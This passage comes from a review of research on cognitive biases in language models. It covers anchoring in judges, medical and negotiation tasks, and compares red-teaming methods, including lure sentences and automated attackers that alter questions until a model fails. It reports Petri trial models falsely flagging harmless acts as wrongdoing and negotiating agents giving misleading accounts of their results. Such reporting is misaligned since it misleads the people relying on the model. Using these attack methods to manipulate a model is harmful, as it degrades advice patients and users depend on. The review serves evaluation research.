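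Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributes to each answer. He divided the prompt into four parts, one of them the anchor, and ran the model on all 16 combinations of them. The anchor's contribution, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to combinations of the other parts. This contribution did not always rise when the model's estimate did. He therefore does not claim that the models share the mental processes behind human anchoring.

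### Can a classifier detect bias?

*CogBias* asked more broadly whether a model's activations show that it is in a biased state. The researchers sorted biases into four families: judgment (including anchoring), information processing, social, and response biases such as picking the first option. They trained linear classifiers on activations from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on the total. If the classifier works, the two conditions separate along a direction in the space of activations.

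In the first version of the experiment, only the unbiased prompts began with a warning to think carefully and stick to the facts. The classifiers were over 99% accurate, even on the earliest layers, where a model has done little processing. The researchers realised that the classifiers were detecting the warning, so they wrote new prompts that include a paragraph of "reasoning guidance" in both conditions. In the judgment family, one version describes mental shortcuts as usually efficient and reasonable, the other warns that they can lead to systematic errors, and the same task follows both. With the new prompts, accuracy averaged 97.8%, ranging from 93.9% for social biases to 99.8% for judgment.

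One objection is that the classifier may be detecting the instruction, which tells the model to trust a shortcut in one condition and to distrust it in the other. The researchers reply that both prompts have the same structure and length and mention the same shortcut, so the classifier can't succeed just by noticing that an instruction is there. They conclude that it detects the model's policy towards the shortcut.

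This reply rules out the flaw in the first version, but it doesn't answer the objection. The two instructions have different content, so a model that understands English should represent them differently whether or not its answer is biased. In the information-processing family, the version meant to encourage bias mentions that vivid events often feel likelier than they are. That reads more like a warning, yet the classifiers still separated it from the other version 98.2% of the time. The guidance for the judgment family concerns examples of similar past situations and never mentions anchors, so it has little to do with anchoring in particular. A better test would be to give a model the same prompt many times and check whether its activations predict which answers will be biased.

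### Steering away from bias

The *CogBias* researchers also tried to change the models' behaviour. They subtracted the average difference between the two conditions from the activations while the model was answering:

new activation = old activation − α × direction

α sets the steering strength. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by between 26% and 32%. The researchers report that Llama lost almost no general ability on 25 other benchmarks, but Qwen's scores fell by an average of 19.0 percentage points when they steered it against judgment biases and 10.8 points when they steered it against information-processing biases.

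Llama's good result on the 25 benchmarks comes from steering at a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. Its best reductions in bias used strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. In an early trial with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy dropped from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 or above. We therefore can't assume that Llama would keep its abilities at the settings that cut bias by a quarter or more.

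A further check casts doubt on the learned directions. At a strength of 1.5, they lowered the bias score by 0.120 on average, while random directions lowered it by 0.113. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant, and random directions did slightly better in three of them. Directions learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. The researchers acknowledge that these results fit a general disturbance of the model, but still argue that the learned directions have a small, consistent advantage, which the three reversals contradict. Almost any push of this size seems to lower the score, perhaps because a disrupted model no longer responds to details of the prompt, including the ones that trigger the bias. The anchoring pathways passed a similar check, since random connections had almost no effect.

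### Copying as a simpler explanation

We know that language models copy text, and copying requires no estimate, adjustment or recall of facts. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. Copying would explain much of what Codex did in the 2022 tests, and may also be why GPT-3 and gpt-oss-120b often gave answers at or near the anchor.

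Copying can't explain every result. In the battery by Malberg and colleagues, the anchor could be a number such as 87 that was not among the options, so a model had to move towards it without repeating it. To do that, the model must represent, at least roughly, which numbers are close together, though it could still simply be favouring numbers like the ones in the prompt. Removing the anchor from the nine options in the pathway study would be a good way to test what the pathways carry. If the options next to the anchor gained probability through the same connections, the pathways would be carrying information about size. If the effect disappeared, the pathways were probably just matching numbers.

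### Do human-like errors count against thought?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that some critics are too quick to conclude from errors like these that language models don't think at all. Most people get the Linda problem wrong, and psychologists conclude that people use a shortcut in that situation, not that they are incapable of judging probabilities. A model's systematic errors might likewise show how it reasons, without implying that it can't.

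One example is a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. In both cases, a familiar question seems to bring up its usual answer before the details are checked.

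Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a mechanical explanation doesn't automatically replace a mental one. We can explain a person's action both by what happened in their neurons and by what they wanted. To dismiss a mental explanation of a model's answer, a critic has to show that the mechanical explanation competes with it and is better. Saying that the model only predicts the next token usually doesn't show this, because predicting the next token of an arithmetic problem can require doing arithmetic.

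The argument that human-like errors don't count against thought is a fair reply to the critics, but it doesn't make those errors evidence of thought or support the claim of a shared mechanism. Anchoring can also have competing explanations. A model might pick an option because its number appeared earlier, or it might start from that number and adjust too little. These explanations predict different answers when the anchor is no longer an option, so researchers can test which is correct by removing it.

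### How far the likeness goes for anchoring

People and many models both move their estimates towards an anchor, and both tend to do so less when they know the answer. But the slot-machine results suggest that they respond differently to incidental numbers, which had no effect on people in Many Labs 2 but shifted the answers of all four models in the pathway study. Selective recall doesn't explain this shift well, because the prompt never asks the model to compare the number with the quantity. Gradual adjustment doesn't either, at least if it means a process that a model could continue for longer on a harder question, because these models answered with a single letter. A general tendency to favour numbers in the prompt would be enough to explain the shift.

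This applies to small open models from 2024 and may not describe current ones. Jhang's results suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 either have little of this tendency left or have learned to suppress it. Their developers don't publish the models' parameters, so outside researchers can't trace the pathways to find out which is true.

Selective recall is still a possible explanation when a model first has to judge whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but Mussweiler and Strack's car experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher could ask a model whether the average car costs more or less than a high or a low figure, then measure how likely it is to name an expensive make when asked for an example of a car. If the model were more likely to do so after the high figure, its behavior would at least resemble that of people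 in the original experiment. The researcher could then use activation patching to test whether that change affects the model's price estimate.

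## Biases in judging, medicine, advice and negotiation

The anchor that moved the Iowa doctors' estimates had no detectable effect on how they treated the patient. Most tests of language models measure only which option the model picks in a short invented problem, or vignette, and nothing follows from the choice. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead use tasks that people already give to models, where a shifted answer could lead to a rejected text, a missed diagnosis or a higher price.

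### Grading a text that failed before

Developers often have one language model grade what another has written. If the grade is too low, the writing model revises the text and the judge grades it again, sometimes with the earlier score still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how that earlier score affects the new grade. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts of fairly good quality, and eight other models graded each one from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The control prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. The treatment prompt contained the same text but described it as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark.

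| Judge | Change in average grade | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in grades was statistically reliable for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attempted 192,000 gradings but used only 20 texts, so Claude's true average drop could still be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.14 points.

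Lower grades alone don't show anchoring, because every earlier score was a fail and the judge could have been responding to that rather than to the number. If the judge anchors on the number, an earlier 1.0 should lower the grade more than an earlier 3.9. The researchers checked this with GPT-4.1 on a piece of creative writing. The average grade was 5.00 in the control, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. They concluded that the size of the earlier score made little difference, but they compared only the first digit of the grades. That digit was almost always 4, so they could have missed a change from 4.2 to 4.5.

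On a summary, the researchers analysed the whole grade. Each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new grade by about 0.27 points, which is the kind of effect the anchoring index measures. A warning to disregard earlier scores removed this link, but the average grade still dropped by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to react both to the number and to being told that the text has failed before. The researchers didn't try a high earlier score, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would raise the grade.

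The judges could not have known that the scores were random, and a low grade is normally some evidence of a weak text. But the score was for an earlier version, and the purpose of grading again is to find out whether the new version is better.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted each case into one of three categories, and an older AI classifier had got 219 right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's 222 mistakes when it didn't see the classifier's answer, but only 25 when it did. On the other 219 cases, a false label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning worked better here, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the false label.

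This experiment is close to real use, except that every label GPT-4.1 saw was wrong. About half of the classifier's labels were right, and seeing those might have helped. Without any labels, GPT-4.1 got 215 of the 441 cases right, slightly fewer than the classifier. We therefore can't tell whether hiding the labels would make the whole system more accurate.

### Finding as many errors as the prompt mentions

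In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. One prompt asked only whether the passage had errors. Others stated an exact number of errors, which was either correct, two too high or two too low.

The error count given in the high prompt was four more than in the low prompt. With the high prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors than with the low one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reported only about 0.2 more and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.1 more. Dividing these differences by four gives anchoring indexes of 0.82 to 0.94 for the GPT and Claude models, well above the usual human range. However, the count was presented as a fact, so the models may have been following what looked like an instruction. For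 this reason, Yang doesn't claim to have found a cognitive mechanism. The Gemini models reported too few errors regardless of the prompt, so their small shifts may not mean that they judged the passages more independently.

In one case, GPT-4o read a passage with four errors and a prompt that said there were six. It listed six, but only one was real. The others included nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. A user who asked for "the six mistakes" in a document could get the same kind of list.

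Telling a model how many errors a passage contains can also make the model look better than it is. In a follow-up with 83 passages, stating the true number raised the models' average score for counting errors by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their score for correcting the right words rose by only 0.04. This could also affect real tests, since the organisers of a 2024 competition on errors in clinical notes used a GPT-4 prompt that said each note contained one error or none.

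### Misleading hints in medicine

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* tested medical models by adding one of seven misleading sentences to 1,273 exam questions. One sentence said that the model had recently diagnosed a similar patient with a particular condition, which was always a wrong answer to the question.

Dietrich (2026), in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to 400 questions in the style of the American radiology board exam. Half of them included images. Ten models, five of them reasoning models, answered each question with an ordinary prompt and with three misleading ones. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a report from the society that publishes the journal, gives the average accuracy:

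| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. On the image questions, all three misleading prompts pushed accuracy below 25%, which suggests they steered the models towards wrong answers instead of just confusing them. The anchoring result on text questions is less clear, because accuracy fell by only 4.4 percentage points and the study had no neutral sentence as a control.

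Two remedies helped, but neither restored the original accuracy. Telling the models to look for misleading cues and ignore them raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. Showing them one example of a misled answer raised it by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 on image questions. The study shows that a radiologist's wrong assumption could greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but not how often radiologists include one in a prompt.

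A doctor who consults a model might also mention a list of suspected conditions. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated this with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the case with a doctor's list that either included or omitted the right diagnosis, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

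On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the good list, partly because they could copy it from the list, and 5.4 points less often with the flawed list. The flawed list caused a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o but no reliable drop for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, the drop was 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

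Based on the averages alone, showing the model a doctor's list would improve the model's own list as long as the doctor's included the right diagnosis more than about a fifth of the time. But this calculation overstates the benefit, because a doctor who already has the right diagnosis gains little from seeing it repeated. The model's help is most useful when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, which is when seeing the doctor's list makes the model's list worse.

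The flawed notes also recommended inappropriate next steps, which doctors had rated for possible harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, the most serious category, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. The average across all the models was 32.1%. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of 20 repeated runs reduced the average to 5.3%.

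Patients can mislead a model in the same way. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports simulated consultations in which patients believed a wrong diagnosis. The accuracy of six older models fell by 7 to 39 points. Their wrong answers matched the patient's belief 47% to 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

### Advice that favours existing policies

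Models showed a reversed status-quo bias in the vignettes of Malberg and colleagues, but in a study of climate-related advice they favored the status quo, as people do. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and policy. The researchers put each question to at least six of 11 models, nearly 55,000 prompts in total. When asked whether to go ahead with a policy, the models answered yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new.

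*Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (ScholarPeer, 2026) reports that the policy questions presented the same trade-off in both versions, and that advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that, across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times as likely to advise keeping the status quo as changing it. If the two versions were equally common, the 70% and 34% imply a ratio of only about two to one across all answers, so the 7.5 must come from a different calculation.

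The form of the question may be one reason for the conflict with the vignettes. Keeping an old policy and rejecting a new one both leave things as they are. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models prefer inaction more strongly than people do, which would produce the Waterloo result. In the vignettes, the model picked from a list of options, so it had to choose an option even to keep the existing arrangement. Cheung and colleagues also found that models tend to answer "no", but this alone can't explain the gap, because it would lower approval of both old and new policies.

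The models may also treat the fact that a policy already exists as evidence for keeping it. Someone once thought it worth adopting, people have adapted to it, and replacing it may be costly, so a careful adviser could reasonably demand more from a new plan. This would fit Jhang's result that models showed no confirmed preference for an option randomly labeled the status quo. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the Waterloo questions but adding that officials had chosen the existing policy by lottery and that switching would cost nothing.

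Models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where sales are very high, than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people buy them. A simple preference for whatever is common locally doesn't explain this, because it should have made the figure in Norway higher. Training text from years when electric cars were rarer could explain the shortfall in both countries.

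These questions are closer to what people ask chatbots than most vignettes are, but the study measured what the models recommended, not whether anyone followed the advice.

### Haggling over a price

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models negotiate the prices of 161 items from the classified-ads website Craigslist. In the main experiment, one model played the seller and another copy played the buyer, each with its own target price. In the control condition, neither side received special instructions. In the treatment condition, the seller was instructed to open above its target, and in a third condition the buyer was also informed of this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

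The researchers scored the result for the buyer as

utility = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − target price)

The buyer's highest acceptable price was 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, but the models were not told this. In one negotiation over a flat, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, so the buyer's highest acceptable price was $2,244. GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,150 in the control, for a utility of (2,244 − 2,150) ÷ (2,244 − 1,530) = 0.13. When the seller opened high, it agreed to pay $2,450, for a utility of −0.29.

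Multiplying the average change in utility by 0.7 gives the increase in the agreed price as a share of the gap between the two targets:

| Model | Seller opens high | Buyer also knows the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29% | 15% |

These effects are large, but the buyer's anchoring may not be their only cause. The instruction could also have made the seller bargain harder after its first offer. In the example of the flat, the opening price rose by $200, from $2,550 to $2,750, but the agreed price rose by $300. A cleaner test would change the first offer and keep the seller's later behaviour the same.

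When the buyer knew about the tactic, the reasoning models o1 and QwQ both lost less utility than the ordinary models. Without a warning, only QwQ did better than the ordinary models. It lost 0.26, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, the model it is based on. OpenAI's o1 lost 0.40, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38.

The models' own accounts of the negotiation did not reliably show how well they had done. Takenami and colleagues compared 50 pairs of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o. In 32 pairs, the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller had opened with a high price, even though the final price was higher. Someone who sends an AI agent to buy something should therefore check the price rather than rely on the agent's report. The items and target prices came from real listings, but no money changed hands, and a human seller might behave differently.

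### A user's earlier messages

*Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (Sun and Kok, 2024) added statements reflecting confirmation or availability bias to general and financial questions. Accuracy fell in all four models tested. But the paper compared the biased prompts with prompts that had nothing added, so some of the loss could have come from the extra text rather than the bias.

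Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, separated the two effects. They took tests for nine biases from the battery by Malberg and colleagues and gave them to eight models with no earlier user message, a neutral one or a biased one. A language model wrote the messages, and three models checked the 24,300 biased ones. These are the average bias scores without their signs for four of the models:

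| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models and lowered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In most models, the biased message gave a lower score than the neutral one, so its biased content did not raise the scores.

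A user message that showed a particular bias, such as loss aversion, was no more likely to increase that bias in the models than to increase another. The planning fallacy, or underestimating how long a task will take, was the only bias that rose consistently across models, while anchoring barely changed.

A higher score might also just mean more erratic answers, as with the random baseline in the original battery. The paper also describes the scoring in two ways, as a formula applied to numerical answers and as a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for a choice among three options, so the exact sizes are hard to interpret. The conversations are more realistic than isolated questions, but they include only one earlier exchange and still end in a vignette.

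### From a shifted answer to harm

A biased answer from a model does harm only if someone acts on it, and a model's advice can also improve people's decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) randomly assigned 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to receive no AI advice, advice they could click to see, advice shown automatically, or advice that encouraged reflection. All participants faced scenarios designed to trigger four biases, including anchoring and sunk-cost bias. The advice could reduce people's biases, but its effect depended on the bias and on how the advice was presented. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants had no real stakes in their decisions.

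None of these studies traces a patient's injury, a financial loss or a bad policy to a biased answer from a model, and records of such harm are scarce. One reason may be that an ordinary log contains the model's answer but not the answer it would have given without the earlier score or the doctor's guess. A company that keeps its prompts could look for biased answers by removing the score or guess from a sample of them, running them again and having experts check every answer that changed.

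## How these tests compare with other ways of finding failures

A team with a fixed budget for testing a model can spend it on bias-inspired probes or on other methods. Which method looks best depends on how the team measures success.

### What to count

The simplest way to compare methods is by the number of failures each finds per prompt sent to the model. This count doesn't distinguish a misplaced comma from a fatal dose, so a team also needs to measure severity. New failures are more useful to find than known ones, and the prompts should resemble what users are likely to send. A result is also more useful if it shows why the model failed, because the team then knows what to change.

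Coverage is how widely the failures are spread. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as

coverage = categories with at least one failure above a set threshold ÷ all categories

A method that finds failures in four of six categories scores 0.67, regardless of how many failures it finds in each. The score only counts failures that fit a category someone listed in advance.

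In this invented example, two methods each get 1,000 queries on the same model:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that caused a failure | 60 | 150 |
| Of these, prompts a user might really send | 45 | 30 |
| Different kinds of failure | 6 | 3 |
| Kinds that nobody had reported before | 1 | 2 |

Method B finds 15 failures per 100 queries and Method A finds 6. If only realistic prompts count, A finds 4.5 and B finds 3. A also finds more kinds of failure, but B finds more new ones. Severity could change the ranking again, for example if one of B's three kinds of failure destroys a user's files and all of A's are minor formatting errors. Combining the rows into one score would not settle which method is better, because the score would depend on the weight given to each row.

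### Six ways to alter a medical question

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It describes an automated red-teaming system in which one AI model alters medical questions until another gets them wrong. Only one of the system's methods, a cognitive lure, is based on human biases.

Most of the questions came from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The 16 models had a median score of 86% on the original questions. The researchers then told the models that more than one option could be correct, and the median fell to 80%. They kept this instruction for the rest of the test. For each model, they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and let the attacking model, OpenAI's o3, alter them in six ways:

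| Alteration | What changes | Likely in real use? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the right answer | Low |
| Question inversion | The question asks which options are *not* the best answer | Low |
| Choice expansion | The number of options rises to eight or nine | Low |
| Narrative distraction | The text gains an irrelevant remark | Medium |
| Cognitive lure | Added sentences favour a wrong answer | High |
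| Physiological impossibility | One measurement becomes impossible, and a new option says so | High |

The last column gives the researchers' own ratings. In one example of the lure, a patient has a small, calcified lump in his lung. The added text mentions a recent similar patient who had a biopsy, a colleague who thought a biopsy seemed right, and a department that usually records a biopsy to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's o4-mini answered the original question correctly but got this version wrong.

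Lures and distractions are not as distinct as they appear in the table. One distraction mentions that the favourite number of a patient's cousin is 13, and one answer option is the molecule IL-13. Another compares the rhythm of a song to a particular heart murmur, which is also an answer option. These remarks are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they repeat part of an answer option, much like the numbers in an anchoring test. Some failures in the distraction category may therefore be closely related to anchoring.

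The attacking model had up to five rounds for each question and stopped as soon as the tested model gave a wrong answer. In each round, it had access to the earlier answers and chose one alteration or a combination to apply to the original question. It avoided combinations that had already failed and used larger ones in the last two rounds.

These are the shares of questions on which each model eventually failed, calculated from o4-mini's published rate and the published differences between models:

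| Failure rate | Models |
|---|---|
| 69% | o4-mini |
| 77% | o3 |
| 80% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 84% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 87% | o3-mini |
| 89% | GPT-4o |
| 92% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 93% | Qwen3-32B |
| 94% | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 96% | QwQ-32B |
| 98% | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 99% | MedGemma |
| 100% | Gemma 3, HuatuoGPT-o1, Llama 4 Scout |

The results are repeatable. In three full runs, o3's failure rate averaged 77.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

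### Why the rates are hard to compare

A model that fails at least once in five attempts gets the same mark as one that fails every time. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ = 0.94

This equals the median failure rate in the study. By the same calculation, o4-mini's 69% corresponds to about 21% per attempt. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacking model learns from earlier answers and its later alterations are harsher. But the example shows why rates from this test are not comparable with rates from a probe that gets one attempt per question.

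Adaptive selection also makes it hard to attribute a failure to one alteration. The alterations an attacker tries first succeed on the questions where the model fails most easily, so later ones are tested only on questions the model has answered correctly through several attempts. If the model fails when a lure is combined with an inverted question, either change alone might have been enough, or the failure might have required both.

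When Pan and colleagues broke down the results by alteration, question inversion had the most impact on MedQA, with an average failure rate of 60%. They argue that a model which can name the best treatment but not the others is matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning about medicine. The scoring could also explain some of these errors, because an inverted question with five options has four right answers and a model has to name all of them. DeepSeek-R1 failed one such question by listing only three.

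Inversion produces the most failures per query but is not very realistic, since doctors rarely ask for every treatment that is not the best one. The lure is realistic, but its success on MedQA is unclear because the researchers call it highly effective in one place and notably ineffective on these questions in another.

Some alterations also change the question in unintended ways. Two doctors checked 100 examples of each kind and judged that 96% of the inverted questions and 97% of the impossible measurements were valid, but only 86% of the expanded sets of options. An added option that is arguably correct could make a good answer look like a failure. None of the six alterations is a neutral rewording, so the test doesn't show how many answers would have changed after a neutral edit of similar size.

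The researchers used a different procedure for HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health questions with marking criteria written by doctors. They chose 192 cases and tested the six models that did best on them. The best, o3, scored only 42% before any changes. The attacker picked one criterion that the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and altered the prompt once to try to make the model miss it. The attacker could use only the lure, the distraction or the impossible measurement.

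The average failure rate was 76%. Over three repeated runs, the rates were 71.5% for o3, 76.4% for MedGemma and 81.1% for Qwen3. A failure here means the new answer missed the chosen criterion, even if it met all the others. The rate is therefore not comparable with the MedQA results, although the two look similar.

*Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from MCML, the Munich research centre where several of the researchers work, announces the study's publication in *Nature Health* and presents the findings as an explanation of why medical AI fails in the real world. The study used exam questions and written cases, so it can show that models are easy to mislead in tests, but not how often doctors or patients mislead them.

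### A fairer contest within the same study

Pan and colleagues also ran a test that gave each type of alteration the same number of attempts. It used 415 multiple-choice questions about matters such as how urgently a patient needs care. Each of 15 models answered the original question five times, and the researchers took the most common answer. An attacking model then made four separate versions of the question, and the researchers recorded whether the most common answer changed:

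| What changed | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|
| One sentence invoking a cognitive bias | 81.1% |
| The patient's emotional tone | 24.1% |
| The patient's identity, such as ethnicity or income | 24.0% |
| The patient's language or style of speech | 23.9% |

The bias-inspired sentence was more than three times as effective as any of the others. It could appeal to a recent case, the views of colleagues, a senior doctor's opinion, fear of lawsuits, habit, or a vivid example. This is the study's best evidence that known human biases are a productive source of tests.

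But the table counts changed answers, which aren't necessarily wrong. The questions deliberately left out detail, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios their doctors wrote had no agreed right answer. When details are missing, it is reasonable to consider a senior colleague's opinion, but usually not a patient's rudeness or income. A change after an identity label may therefore be the more serious failure, although it was much less common.

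The bias sentence also had an advantage in the comparison because it could recommend a specific action, while calling a patient well educated does not suggest any treatment. A better control would be a sentence of the same length that gave the same recommendation without invoking a bias, such as "Another option is to perform a biopsy." If that sentence changed nearly as many answers, the recommendation would explain most of the effect.

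The researchers suggest that models resisted the lure better on MedQA because they had seen so many similar exam questions in training. If so, a method's ranking can depend on the test questions as well as on the measure used to compare methods. A team that tested only on well-known exam questions might wrongly conclude that bias-inspired probes find very few failures.

### Searching for prompts that fail

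A probe starts with a hypothesis about what will go wrong. An automated search can find failures that nobody had a theory about, because it tries a large number of prompts, keeps those that cause failures, and varies them to find more.

Wei and colleagues compared their search with other methods on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and gave every method the same number of queries. Their search found 47 failures, an earlier automated method called AdvPrompter found 23, fixed templates found 18, and human experts found 12. Of the 47 failures, 21 were of high severity and 12 followed patterns that they considered new. The search found failures in all six categories they had chosen.

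This comparison covers safety failures, so it is only indirect evidence about reliability. Bias-inspired probes most resemble the fixed templates, but a template for causing unsafe behaviour has little else in common with a test for anchoring. The equal query budget also limits the program while hardly affecting the expert, who may spend an hour thinking about one query when a program could send thousands in that time.

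The search also uses an automatic detector to decide which prompts to keep. If the detector sometimes marks acceptable answers as failures, the search will tend to collect prompts that trigger this mistake. The reported accuracy of 89% is therefore less reassuring for a search than for a fixed set of questions. People need to check the final list, preferably without knowing which method produced each item.

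Searches also tend to return many versions of one failure. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues require the prompts to be diverse and cover all the categories. Bias-inspired probes have some variety from the start, because tests for anchoring target different errors from tests for framing.

### Tests written by models and agents that investigate

A language model can also write the tests. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) produced 154 sets of questions this way from short descriptions of the behaviour to look for. It found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. This method can test almost any behaviour that someone can describe in a sentence, so it does not need a matching experiment on people.

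Bias-inspired testing overlaps with model-written testing. For example, Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the details of their 30,000 bias tests. Model-written questions also inherit the weaknesses of the model that writes them. If the model gets a topic wrong, it may write a bad question about it and mark the wrong answer as correct.

Most of these tests consist of a single question, so they miss failures that develop over a long task. Auditing agents address this by holding a whole conversation with the model. For example, in Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation, and an AI agent plays the users and simulates the tools that the model can use. Another model then reads and scores the transcripts.

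In a trial of Petri, models acting inside imaginary companies sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to a story that resembled a scandal without checking whether anything bad had happened. A short question about sugar would probably not have revealed this error, because it depended on the surrounding story. But long conversations cost more to run and make it harder to tell which detail caused a failure. A pair of prompts that differ in one sentence makes the cause much clearer.

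### Collecting mistakes that models have already made

Testers can also collect real mistakes without starting from a theory of how models fail. In red-teaming exercises with people, participants draw on their own knowledge of what users ask. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested models on realistic clinical cases. They produced 376 different prompts, fewer than five per person on average, and six medically trained reviewers rechecked the answers. This work is slow, but the prompts are closer to real use than inverted exam questions.

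Such a collection can stay useful after the original models are gone. Pan and colleagues took 131 prompts from this exercise that had caused errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gave them unaltered to 15 newer models. Every model made errors on about half of the prompts or more, according to an automated checker that was right 82% of the time in a separate test. Because the researchers chose prompts that had caused errors before, these rates don't measure how often the models are wrong in ordinary use.

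Bias-inspired probes begin with questions that people tend to get wrong, so they are unlikely to reveal mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examines whether models answer easy questions reliably. It corrects existing sets of questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a mistake by the model and not a faulty question. Six of the sets cover mathematics, from single operations to high-school problems. A model passes a set only if it answers every question correctly, and the hardest set it passes marks the limit of its reliability. The standard is strict, but small error rates add up in daily use. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each question would get five in a row right only 86% of the time.

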